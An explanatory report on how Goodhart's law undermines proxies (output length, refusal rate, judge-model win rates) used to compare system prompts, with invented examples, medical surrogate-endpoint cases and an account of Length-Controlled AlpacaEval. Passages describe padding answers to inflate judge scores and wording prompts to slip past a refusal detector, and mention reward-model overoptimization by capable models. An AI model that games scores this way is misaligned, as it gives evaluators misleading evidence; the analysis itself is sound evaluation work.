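# Goodhart's law in measuring system-prompt effects: when output length and refusal rate stop tracking helpfulness

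## What is measured when two system prompts are compared

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation with a language model and that applies to every response. It can give the assistant a name and a manner, rule out certain topics, fix the format of answers, or supply facts. Developers rewrite these prompts often and must decide each time whether the new version is better. They mostly rely on measures that are easy to count, such as how long the answers are, how often the assistant declines a request, which answer a second model picks, and how many users click the thumbs-up. Under Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, such measures tend to stop tracking the goal once people use them to make decisions.

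### The prompt and the comparison

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts a system prompt at the start of every conversation in its own apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a page publishing some of these prompts, the prompt provides up-to-date information, such as details of current products, and encourages behaviours such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it periodically to improve Claude's responses. These revisions do not apply to developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API.

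OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes system messages from developer messages. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever builds the application, such as an online shop with a customer-service chatbot. This report uses "system prompt" for both, since both govern the conversation and users may not know that either exists.

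To compare two system prompts, a team runs the same model on the same set of requests under each prompt. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same request under the same prompt can yield different answers, and the team repeats each run several times. It then summarizes the answers for each prompt as a single number.

*PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models handle long-term memories about a user, ran a subset of 50 samples under three system prompts, in the styles of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In that order, the failure rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were 0.26, 0.34 and 0.30 in one category and 0.12, 0.16 and 0.08 in another. In the third category, the rate was 0.58 under all three prompts. The researchers concluded that the choice of prompt had no systematic effect, which seems right, because a gap of 0.08 in 50 samples is four answers. A team looking for a best prompt could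 still have picked the ChatGPT style based on the first category or the Claude style based on the second.

A comparison of two system prompts has to hold everything else fixed, including things nobody thinks of as part of the prompt. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested the effect of the current date, which some systems insert into the system prompt without telling the user. Across nine models and six datasets, changing only the date shifted accuracy by up to 6% on multiple-choice questions, 14% on mathematical reasoning and 7% on code, and it changed the rankings of models. Typical shifts must be smaller, but when the researchers also tested six versions of the prompt's wording, the date mattered about as much as the wording. If a team tests the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Thursday, the difference it measures may come from the date.

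The model also has to stay the same, because a prompt's effect depends on the model it is tested on. *One Battle After Another* (2025), a benchmark for following instructions over many turns of conversation, compared results with and without a system prompt that spelled out the task. Without the prompt, Gemini-3-pro lost the most, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 3% on the benchmark's robustness score and Llama-4 gained about 2%.

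All this care goes into making sure that the difference between two numbers is real. It does nothing to make the number worth having.

### Helpfulness and its stand-ins

The team wants to know which variant makes the assistant more helpful. Helpfulness means how far a response gets the user's legitimate task done, correctly and without undue burden on the user, including the time spent reading it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its models to have, similarly excludes from helpfulness both "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and watered-down help that hedges everything and refuses when in doubt.

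Helpfulness is hard to judge from a transcript. If a tenant asks for help writing to a landlord about damp, there is no answer key, because many different letters would do. Whether the letter worked becomes clear only weeks later, and the developer won't see the result. Some tenants want a finished letter, while others want to understand their rights first. OpenAI describes the same difficulty with requests for code, where some people want an explanation and others just want code that runs, and it concedes that its default behaviours will not suit all users and contexts.

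A developer can measure helpfulness more accurately by following up with users or paying experts to work through the answers, but both are slow. A team that changes its prompt twice a week needs a result the same day, so it uses a proxy, a quantity measured in place of helpfulness because it is cheaper or faster to measure. The common proxies were all sensible choices at first.

Output length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, not counting the system prompt. Tokens cost money and take time to read, so a shorter answer is better if it does the same job. But a longer answer has room for an extra step, an exception or a warning about a deadline. Two teams can therefore disagree about whether the same drop in tokens is a saving or a sign that the answers got worse.

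The refusal rate is the share of responses that a stated test classifies as declining the request. When the assistant declines a reasonable request, the user gets little or no help, so a lower refusal rate should mean that more users are helped.

Output length and refusal rate are both counts, and neither measures whether the answer is right. To do better, developers use a judge model, a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge picks a variant's response over a baseline response. Judge models are attractive because they process the whole answer and can work through thousands of pairs overnight, and because a team can check a sample of their picks against human ones.

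Clicks are appealing for a different reason. They come from the person who had the task, and a thumbs-up is the closest thing in the log to that person's opinion.

Developers also check whether the model did what the prompt told it to do. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how system prompts change the computation inside a model, describes such compliance as the general way of judging a system prompt. That is reasonable if the instructions were good, but *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It used a regression to link the components of system prompts to performance across languages, and found that lines about role and style were associated with lower accuracy and consistency. In some outputs, it reports, the model put stylistic conformity ahead of relevance to the task. The regression shows association on benchmark questions and doesn't prove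 that a line about tone will harm a support assistant. Still, it makes it plausible that a prompt could get full marks for compliance while the answers get worse.

Writing rubrics takes more work than counting words, but grading with them is much closer to reading the answers. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a set of 596 test prompts that cover 225 separate points in the Model Spec, each with a short rubric explaining what compliance would look like. These rubrics measure agreement with OpenAI's specification, which only partly overlaps with helpfulness to a given shop's customers.

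### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says he is better known for this throwaway line than for hundreds of more serious academic articles.

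The regularities he had in mind were monetary. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money as a way of controlling inflation. There are several ways to define that quantity, and each bank tended to pick the definition that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. A first-person account of the episode, which reads as Goodhart's own but circulates as an unattributed repost under the title *Goodhart's law* (2018), adds a detail that matters here: the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The oil shock and the property boom could explain a general decline, but they do not obviously explain that. (Some of it would have happened anyway. Whatever has the best record out of several candidates probably owes part of the record to luck.)

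The version most people quote came later, from the anthropologist Strathern (1997). Her paper *'Improving ratings'*, about the spread of audit in British universities, drew on work by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin and put it this way: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is catchier than Goodhart's wording but slightly misleading for anyone who works on prompts, because "target" suggests that somebody announced one. A team can start the same process without announcing a target, just by keeping whichever variant scored better on the measure.

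The next step was to ask how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they sort such effects into four types:

- **Regressional:** choosing the option with the highest score also means choosing one whose score probably flatters it.
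- **Extremal:** pushing the proxy far outside its usual range leads to places where the old relationship no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the person in charge acts on the system in order to raise the proxy, and the action breaks the connection that made the proxy informative.
- **Adversarial:** someone else, with goals of their own, changes what they do because of the measure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional type of Goodhart's law with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with skill, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

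*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this classification, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful and that the regressional type doesn't feel like something the original law was about. The second objection has some force, since Goodhart was talking about control and a regressional error requires only picking from a list. But work on prompts is mostly picking from a list, so it would be a mistake to leave that type out.

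### Three failures that look alike

People tend to say "Goodhart" whenever a number has misled them. Three different faults go under the name, and they need different repairs.

Sometimes the proxy was never valid. Suppose a shop's support team counts its assistant's answers that begin with "Sorry" as refusals, but most of them are apologies for late parcels. The count was almost unrelated to refusals even before anyone used it to choose a prompt, so the team needs a different detector, and using this one more sparingly won't help.

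A proxy can also be valid for comparing models but useless for comparing prompts. Across models, longer answers might well be better because a more capable model has more information to include. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case with this structure, in which length correlates with quality only because informativeness increases both. Selecting by a score that rewards length then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper is about models that score answers during training, but the same logic applies to prompts. Adding a line to the system prompt that asks for at least 400 words makes the answers longer without changing what the model knows. A correlation across models is therefore no evidence about how that line affects helpfulness. To get that evidence, a team has to vary the prompt on one model and check whether helpfulness changes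 with length.

A proxy can also work until the team starts using it to choose prompts. Suppose a judge model's win rates agree with customers' reports over the first six prompts, which the team wrote without considering the judge. The team then generates two hundred rewrites and keeps the top scorer. A rewrite can come top because its answers are better or because they have some feature that the judge overrates, and a search through two hundred candidates gives the second kind many chances to win. The agreement over the first six prompts is little evidence of which kind has won. Of the three faults, only this one fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because the optimising does the damage. The amount of damage depends on the proxy's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows in a simple mathematical model that if very large errors are common enough,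 results on the actual goal get worse as the score rises among the top scorers, whereas with well-behaved errors the harm is slight.

### One request under three prompts

This example and its token counts are invented. On a Wednesday, a customer tells a walking-boot company's support assistant that her new boots are a size too small and that she leaves for a walking holiday on Saturday. She asks whether she can exchange them in a shop and whether the assistant can refund the £9 she paid for express delivery. The company's shops exchange boots on the spot. The assistant cannot issue refunds, but a payments team can, and there is a form for requesting one. The developer runs the request under three system prompts that differ only in their instructions about response length.

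The terse prompt caps answers at two sentences, and the answer is "Yes, you can exchange them within 30 days. Details are on our returns page." That page first describes exchanges by post, which take a week.

Under the standard prompt, which sets no length, the assistant writes: "Yes, any branch will swap them on the spot if you bring the boots and your order number. Phone first to check they have your size. I can't refund the delivery fee from this chat, but the payments team can: the form is under My Orders."

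The verbose prompt calls for warm, thorough answers that cover every option. The customer gets thanks, an apology, a paragraph on how sizes vary between makers and five steps for returning boots by post. The fourth paragraph mentions that branches also do exchanges. The customer is told that the delivery fee "may be eligible for review", but not who reviews it.

| Prompt | Tokens | Flagged as a refusal | What the customer still has to do |
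|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 17 | No | Find out that branches exchange boots; ask again about the fee |
| Standard | 55 | Yes | Phone a branch; fill in the form |
| Verbose | 340 | No | Spot the branch exchange in the fourth paragraph; ask again about the fee |

If the developer wants to minimise tokens, the terse prompt ranks first and the verbose one last, but if he treats tokens as a sign of thoroughness, the order reverses. A refusal detector that searches for "I can't" flags only the standard answer, so the other two tie for first place. The customer would rank the standard answer first, because she can have boots that fit by Thursday and knows where to ask for her £9. She would rank the verbose answer second, because it contains the fact she needs if she reads that far, and the terse one last, because it may well lead her to post the boots back and go on holiday without them.

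## How changing or choosing a prompt breaks the link

The developer at the boot company could read all three answers and see which one served the customer. With ten thousand requests he would have only the scores, so he needs to know how a prompt can raise a score without helping anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of Goodhart effect, and each corresponds to one way this can happen. A small calculation with invented figures shows how each works, with quality and judge scores in points on a scale of roughly 100.

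### Instructions that act on the score directly

Suppose that a judge model's score for an answer equals the answer's true quality plus 0.01 points for every word:

score = quality + 0.01 × words

The developer adds the line "be detailed" to the system prompt. Answers get 300 words longer, and because customers now have to dig for the part they need, quality falls by 1 point. The score changes by −1 + (0.01 × 300) = +2. The line looks like a solid improvement, and it would have looked like one at any loss of quality below 3 points. (Experiments that tell a model to be verbose or concise have measured this kind of bias in real judges.)

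In the causal type of Goodhart's law, the instruction changes the score by a path that bypasses quality. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. They also describe interventions partway along the causal chain from goal to metric. A prompt that bans the words "I can't" is this kind of intervention when a detector measures refusals. Normally, whether the assistant can do a task affects its wording, and the detector responds to that wording. Once the prompt fixes the wording, the detector finds no refusals, whether or not the customer got any help.

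Even if length tracks quality in ordinary answers, it may stop doing so when the prompt changes. Suppose the team grades a few hundred ordinary answers in which every useful fact takes 50 words and adds half a point of quality. Answers with 300 extra words then score 3 points higher, and the correlation is perfect. The facts produce both the extra words and the extra quality, as they do in the longer answers of more capable models. Adding "Be detailed" to the prompt produces 300 more words of restatement but no new facts, and quality falls by 1 point instead of rising by the 3 the team expected.

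Manheim and Garrabrant write this structure with a shared cause, X:

metric ~ normal(X, σₘ²)

goal ~ normal(X, σ₉²)

The metric and the goal each equal X plus an independent error, and the two σ² terms are the variances of those errors. The metric and the goal are correlated only because X varies from answer to answer, so the correlation disappears if X is held fixed. In the team's log, X is the number of useful facts, which differs a lot between requests. The instruction changes length without changing X, so the log contains no evidence about the instruction's effect on helpfulness. Pasting the shop's exchange policy into the prompt would raise X, making the answers both longer and better. Someone who knows only that answers grew by 300 words can't tell which edit the developer made.

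Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, give a medical example with the same structure. A pregnant woman's risk of passing HIV to her baby is strongly correlated with her count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. But raising the count with a drug late in pregnancy would not reduce the risk, because the amount of virus in her body influences both.

They also report an error in the opposite direction. In a trial on chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, interferon cut serious recurrent infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on two laboratory measures that the planners had seriously considered using as the main outcome. Similarly, when a developer corrects a wrong phone number in a system prompt, the improvement won't show up in the token count or the refusal rate.

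### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers call a measurement that stands in for the real outcome a surrogate endpoint. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, describes the paradox with a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome in place of the second condition. People usually check for this correlation, which is weaker evidence than a causal effect.

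The classic case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. By the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with many skipped beats had an unusually high risk of sudden death, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. As NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) recounts, many doctors reasoned that the drugs must therefore prevent sudden death. Many also felt that a placebo-controlled trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed so obvious. According to Fleming and Powers, over a quarter of a million Americans a year received encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs.

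The trial went ahead anyway. It randomised patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so by the surrogate these were the treatment's successes. After an average of ten months, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%. (Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled the death rate, but these totals give a ratio of about 2.4.)

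Fleming and Powers treat the trial as a case of off-target effects, in which a drug does harm by a route that the surrogate doesn't capture. "Be detailed" has the same structure. However, the paradox can arise without any such route. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, set out a hypothetical example from Chen and colleagues in which an antiarrhythmic drug affects the outcome only by suppressing the arrhythmia. The patients fall into two groups that the researchers cannot tell apart:

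| | Group A (30% of patients) | Group B (70% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of suppression without the drug | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Chance of suppression with the drug | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Chance of a good outcome if not suppressed | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Chance of a good outcome if suppressed | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Across all patients, the drug raises the chance of suppression by 0.622, and suppression raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.301. Multiplying the two suggests a benefit of about 0.19. The true effect is a loss of about 0.05. Nearly all the extra suppression happens in group B, where it hardly matters, while group A loses some of the suppression that it badly needs:

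0.3 × (−0.19 × 0.98) + 0.7 × (0.97 × 0.01) ≈ −0.049

A prompt can do this too. Suppose a rewritten prompt adds numbered steps to almost every answer to a simple question, where they make little difference, and removes them from a fifth of the repair guides, where customers need them. The share of answers with steps rises sharply and steps are helpful on average, yet customers as a whole are worse off. A team would detect this problem by breaking down its results by type of request, but it would not detect the harm from an instruction like "be detailed" this way if the instruction harmed every type equally.

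Yin and colleagues show that a large enough effect of the surrogate on the outcome rules the paradox out, and they derive the threshold from data available before a new trial's outcomes are known. With the figures in the table, the threshold is about 0.37 and the effect of suppression is only 0.30, so the test would not have ruled the paradox out. The test is hard to apply to prompts because it requires the causal effect of length on helpfulness, which developers rarely know.

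*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the surrogate upwards across its whole range, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The instruction "Be detailed" fails the last condition. A 400-word answer contains eight useful facts under the old prompt, but only two facts and 300 words of restatement under the new one. Checking for this requires someone to grade answers of equal length from both prompts, which is the work the proxy was supposed to save.

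A proxy's record over past changes is a better basis for trusting it. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that in cancer trials, a surrogate can predict which patients survive longer even though a treatment's effect on the surrogate does not predict its effect on survival. The two effects need to agree from one trial to the next. Here, a prompt edit corresponds to a trial. A team can learn more about its proxy from thirty past edits, each with a measured change in the proxy and in helpfulness, than from a million graded answers to a single prompt.

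A proxy that has tracked helpfulness well across past edits can still be wrong about the next one. In *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) point out that even when a surrogate's effects correlate strongly with the true effects across trials, the two can have opposite signs when the true effects are small. Small effects are probably usual for edits to a mature prompt. If the changes in proxy and helpfulness follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, with a correlation of 0.8, about one in five of the edits that raise the proxy will lower helpfulness.

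Evidence that ties conversation scores to real outcomes is scarce and easy to misread. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model use a seven-part rubric to score 60 sales conversations by human agents on a Chinese matchmaking platform, and compared the scores with verified purchases. The correlation with purchases was 0.27 for the overall score, 0.37 for how well the agent drew out the customer's needs, and 0.02 for how well the agent remembered earlier parts of the conversation. An earlier pilot with 14 conversations had seemed to link higher scores to fewer sales, which the researchers later attributed largely to mixing human and AI agents in one sample.

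So a reversal in the log can be as spurious as a correlation. The later result is more believable, but it comes from human agents and measures purchases, which are not the same as help. No one tested whether instructing an agent to ask more about needs would increase sales.

### Answers longer than any the team has seen

The extremal type needs no hidden cause. Suppose that helpfulness really does depend on length, rising at first as the answer gains room for what the customer needs and then falling as reading becomes a chore:

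helpfulness = 70 − (length − 4)²

Length is in hundreds of words, so the best answer has 400 words. Nearly all answers under the current prompt have between 100 and 200 words. Over that range, helpfulness rises from 61 to 66, and a straight line between those two scores is never off by more than a quarter of a point. The team concludes that every extra 100 words adds 5 points.

| Words | Helpfulness predicted from the line | Actual helpfulness |
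|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 61 |
| 200 | 66 | 66 |
| 400 | 76 | 70 |
| 600 | 86 | 66 |
| 800 | 96 | 54 |

Asking for 400 words would be a good decision, although an answer that used to have 100 words gains only 9 points instead of the predicted 15. At 800 words, the answers are worse than the original 100-word ones. The original data don't show this decline because the bend is too slight to notice between 100 and 200 words. A system prompt makes the mistake easy because it applies to every response, so a single line can move the whole distribution to lengths that used to occur only for the occasional request that needed them.

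Manheim and Garrabrant call this version model insufficiency, meaning that the relationship was always curved and the team fitted something too simple. In the other version, which they call a change in regime, the rule itself switches at some value a of the metric M:

goal = M + x if M ≤ a

goal = M + y if M > a

Suppose the shop's chat window cuts off every answer at 500 words. Adding words may well help up to that limit, but beyond it the customer loses the end of the answer, which might be the link to the form. A curve fitted to shorter answers would not reveal the limit, though someone who had used the chat window might know about it.

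*Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation goes further. The problem doesn't arise with typical outputs, only when a team optimises too hard. It is therefore much safer to raise response length from 150 words to 250 and check the results than to go straight to 800.

### The best of twenty variants

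If a team writes 20 variants of its prompt, tests each on a small set of requests and keeps the one with the highest score, it will overestimate the improvement. This happens even if the judge is right on average, length doesn't affect the scores, and every answer stays in the usual range.

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional type of Goodhart's law as M = G + noise, where M is the measured effect of a variant and G is its true effect. Suppose the true effects, relative to the current prompt, have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors are all independent and normal. Variances add, so the measured effects have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24 points.

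The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average. The winning prompt's measured gain is therefore about 1.87 × 2.24 ≈ 4.2 points.

How much of this is real? True effects account for 1 part in 5 of the variance in the measured effects. With normal errors, the expected true effect of a variant is the same fraction of its measured effect:

E[G | M] = M × 1 / (1 + 4) = M / 5

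The winner's true gain is therefore about 0.8 points (4.2 / 5). The other 3.4 points are luck and will disappear when the team runs the prompt on new requests. The winner also has a little under a one in five chance of being worse than the prompt it replaces.

Writing more variants makes the exaggeration worse. With 200 variants instead of 20, the winner's average measured gain rises by 1.9 points, from 4.2 to 6.1, while its real gain rises by only 0.4, from 0.8 to 1.2.

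*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat and recommends a Bayesian correction, which here means dividing the measured gain by 5. Manheim and Garrabrant say this form cannot be avoided. Both are right. The division corrects the estimated gain, but it shrinks every variant's score by the same factor, so the same variant wins and the team still misses better ones that had bad luck. The correction changes the choice only when some tests were noisier than others. A variant that scored 5 points in a test with noise of 2 has an expected true effect of 1 point. One that scored 3 in a test with noise of 1 has an expected true effect of 1.5, so the team should prefer the second variant.

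Assuming normal errors may also make the result too optimistic. With normal errors, the top-scoring prompt is always the best choice, and at worst selection wastes effort. When very large errors are common, choosing the top-scoring prompt can do harm, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls the strong form of the law. A judge that occasionally gives full marks to a confident but wrong answer makes such errors.

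### Writers who know the metric

All this assumes that nobody is trying to fool the judge. The adversarial type of Goodhart's law begins when someone with other goals knows how the developer will choose a prompt.

Suppose the boot company pays a freelancer a bonus for every point that a new prompt adds to the judge's score. She can spend a day studying complaints and write a line that raises quality by half a point, or spend ten minutes on a line that adds 100 words and lowers quality by a third of a point, the same rate as "be detailed". A week of careful work raises both quality and the score by 2.5 points. Each padding line gains a point for length and loses a third of a point for quality, so four of them raise the score by 4 × (1 − ⅓) ≈ 2.7 points in less than an hour, while quality falls by 1.3. The bonus gives her a reason to pad that she didn't have before. Manheim and Garrabrant call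 this a cobra effect, after the story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

In their other case, no one rewards the writer for the score. He has his own goal and relies on the developer's selection to achieve it. They model the developer's metric as the developer's goal plus an unrelated quantity X, and the writer makes X correlate with his own goal. Suppose a colleague in marketing wants the assistant to mention the loyalty scheme in every answer, and he knows that the judge rewards a warm closing sentence. He submits ten prompt variants in which the warmest closings are the ones that mention the scheme. The developer picks the top scorer in good faith and gets the advertisement. Warmth and advertising are unrelated across the full range of possible prompts, but they are correlated among these ten because the colleague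 chose them that way.

Most people who write prompts are not trying to cheat, but they can still weaken the link between a metric and helpfulness. Someone who sees every week that longer answers win will start to write prompts that produce them, and may sincerely come to think longer answers are better. A program that automatically rewrites prompts and keeps the ones that score well can also end up favoring longer answers. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out deliberate manipulation by the model because it considered the models it studied not capable enough, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were.

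### What more data can fix

Running more requests helps when a result is doubtful because of random noise. Suppose the 20 variants had 25 requests each, which gave the noise of 2 points. With 100 requests each, the noise halves to 1 point, the winner's measured gain falls to 2.6 points, and its real gain rises to 1.3. With 400 each, the measured gain is 2.1 and the real gain is 1.7. The real gain can't average more than 1.87, which is what the team would get if it could see the true effects.

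Retesting only the winner on fresh requests takes much less work. It gives an unbiased estimate of around 0.8, but it doesn't recover the better variants that lost.

Some of the noise in M = G + noise doesn't average out over requests. If a judge scores one variant's answers higher because of their headings, it will do the same on the next thousand requests. This error counts as noise in the formula because it varies between variants. Only a second measure that doesn't share the judge's bias would expose it, and people usually use human labels on a sample of answers.

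To detect an extremal failure, the team needs helpfulness grades for answers at the new length. Fifty graded answers of about 800 words would probably be enough. Another million answers of 100 to 200 words would give a very precise slope for that range, but the team still couldn't use it to judge answers of 800 words.

If an instruction directly raises the proxy while lowering quality, more data makes a team more likely to choose the worse prompt. Suppose "Be detailed" raises the score by 2 points and lowers quality by 1. In a test on 25 requests, with a standard error of 2 points, the new prompt outscores the old one 84% of the time, so the team has a 16% chance of rejecting it by luck. With 100 requests, it outscores the old one 98% of the time. With 2,500, the team measures a score increase of about 2 points, with a standard error of 0.2, and has no statistical reason to doubt the increase.

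When a writer who knows the metric pads the output, the score gain also persists in a larger test, for the same reason. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* expected causal and regressional effects to look similar in its own experiments, and a lucky winner and a padded one look alike on a chart of scores. A retest on fresh requests separates them, because the lucky winner drops from 4.2 points to about 0.8 while "be detailed" stays at 2. A gain that persists on retest is a real gain in score, but it may not benefit customers. To find out whether it does, the team has to measure something that the instruction can't directly affect.

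## Longer answers and higher scores

In the boot company's invented figures, the line "be detailed" raised the judge's score by 2 points while making the answers worse. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how such a line affects a real judge's verdicts. Its figures come from models that are long out of date, but its design is still instructive because each model answered the same requests three times, with only one line of its prompt changed.

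### What one line did to the win rate

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. The model being tested and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that matches the baseline gets 50%.

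The benchmark's designers at first did nothing about length, because the human raters in their data also preferred longer answers. That was defensible while AlpacaEval was a development tool. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for length much further than a human's.

Dubois and colleagues ran each model with its standard prompt, with the line "Answer with as much detail as possible", and with a line that began "Be as concise as possible" and went on to ask for all the necessary information. These are three of the six models they tested:

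| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo's standard score is 50.0% by construction, because it compares the model's standard answers with themselves. The other two scores in that row also compare the model with itself. Its knowledge was the same in all three runs, yet changing one line of the prompt moved its win rate across a range of 41 points. Changing that line could also reorder models. Claude 2.1 scored lower than Mixtral when both had the standard prompt, but Claude 2.1 with the verbose line scored 6 points higher than Mixtral with the standard prompt.

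None of this shows that the detailed answers were worse, and they may well have contained more that a reader could use. Dubois and colleagues objected to the swings because they wanted scores to reflect content more than style, and because people read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, not of models plus prompts. The second reason doesn't apply to a team choosing a system prompt. That team wants to know the prompt's effect, and a measure designed to be insensitive to prompts could hide a real improvement.

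### Taking length out of the score

What would the win rate have been if both answers to every instruction had been equally long? Dubois and colleagues estimated this by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts, with a separate term for length, and then removing that term. The regression predicts the probability that the tested model wins a comparison:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

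The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and positive numbers become higher probabilities.

The model term is the tested model's general strength minus the baseline's. The instruction term allows for the fact that the baseline finds some requests harder than others, and that models differ in how much they gain from this. The length term is

length = φ × tanh(d / s)

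where d is the length of the tested answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is the strength of the link between length and verdict for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length counts for less and less. It is 0.76 when an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three.

A joint regression over the more than 120 models on the leaderboard first estimates how hard each instruction is. A separate regression for each model then estimates the other coefficients with those difficulty estimates held fixed, so adding a new model doesn't change existing scores. To get the adjusted win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, compute the probability of a win on each of the 805 instructions from the remaining terms, and average the results.

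As a hypothetical example, suppose that "be detailed" makes answers slightly worse, so that the model term is −0.2, and that every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. With φ at 1 and the instruction term ignored, the length term is 0.76 and the raw win rate is logistic(−0.2 + 0.76), or 64%. Setting the length term to zero lowers the win rate to logistic(−0.2), or 45%.

The adjusted score still behaves like a win rate. Swapping the two models turns a score of 45% into 55%, and a model compared with itself gets exactly 50%. Dividing the raw win rate by a function of length, as others had proposed, generally breaks these properties.

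Someone who knows the formula can also exploit it. Suppose a developer cuts nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and leaves intact only those that are much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The short answers lose and the long ones do well, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the adjusted one was 25.9%. To limit this effect, they added regularisation, a penalty that grows with the size of φ. The regression then explains poor results through the model term first and uses length only for what remains. This lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one.

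The paper's main evidence that the length adjustment works comes from comparing models. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement might be luck (p = 0.07). This is weak evidence that the adjustment works for comparing two prompts on one model, because switching models changes ability far more than switching prompts usually does.

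### What the adjustment left behind

The adjusted scores for the same three models were:

| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 41.4 points | 9.7 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 10.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 15.2 points | 12.1 points |

The adjustment removes most of the effect of the verbosity lines for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but not for Claude 2.1. Dubois and colleagues measure the sensitivity by a normalised standard deviation, which falls from 25% to 10%. This looks better than the last row partly because Claude 2.1's adjusted scores are higher overall. After the adjustment, the verbose line still raises Claude 2.1's score by 5 points. Either its detailed answers really were better or the regression missed some of the judge's bias.

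The same doubt applies to GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers, which still lose 8 points. The instruction was to keep all the necessary information, but the model may have left out things that readers needed, a kind of harm that other experiments have measured directly. Or the judge may have penalised short answers more than the length term allowed for, which is possible because the regularisation deliberately keeps φ small. Both explanations predict a score somewhat below 50%, so we can't tell from the adjusted score which is right.

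The regression estimates the length effect φ from differences among the 805 answers a model gave under one prompt. If a line in the prompt makes nearly every answer shorter than the baseline's, the data contain few pairs of equal length, and the score "at equal length" is an extrapolation. Some answers are also long because the request needed a long answer. φ then includes both the value of the extra facts and the judge's bias toward longer answers, and setting the length term to zero removes both.

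### Length as a carrier of information

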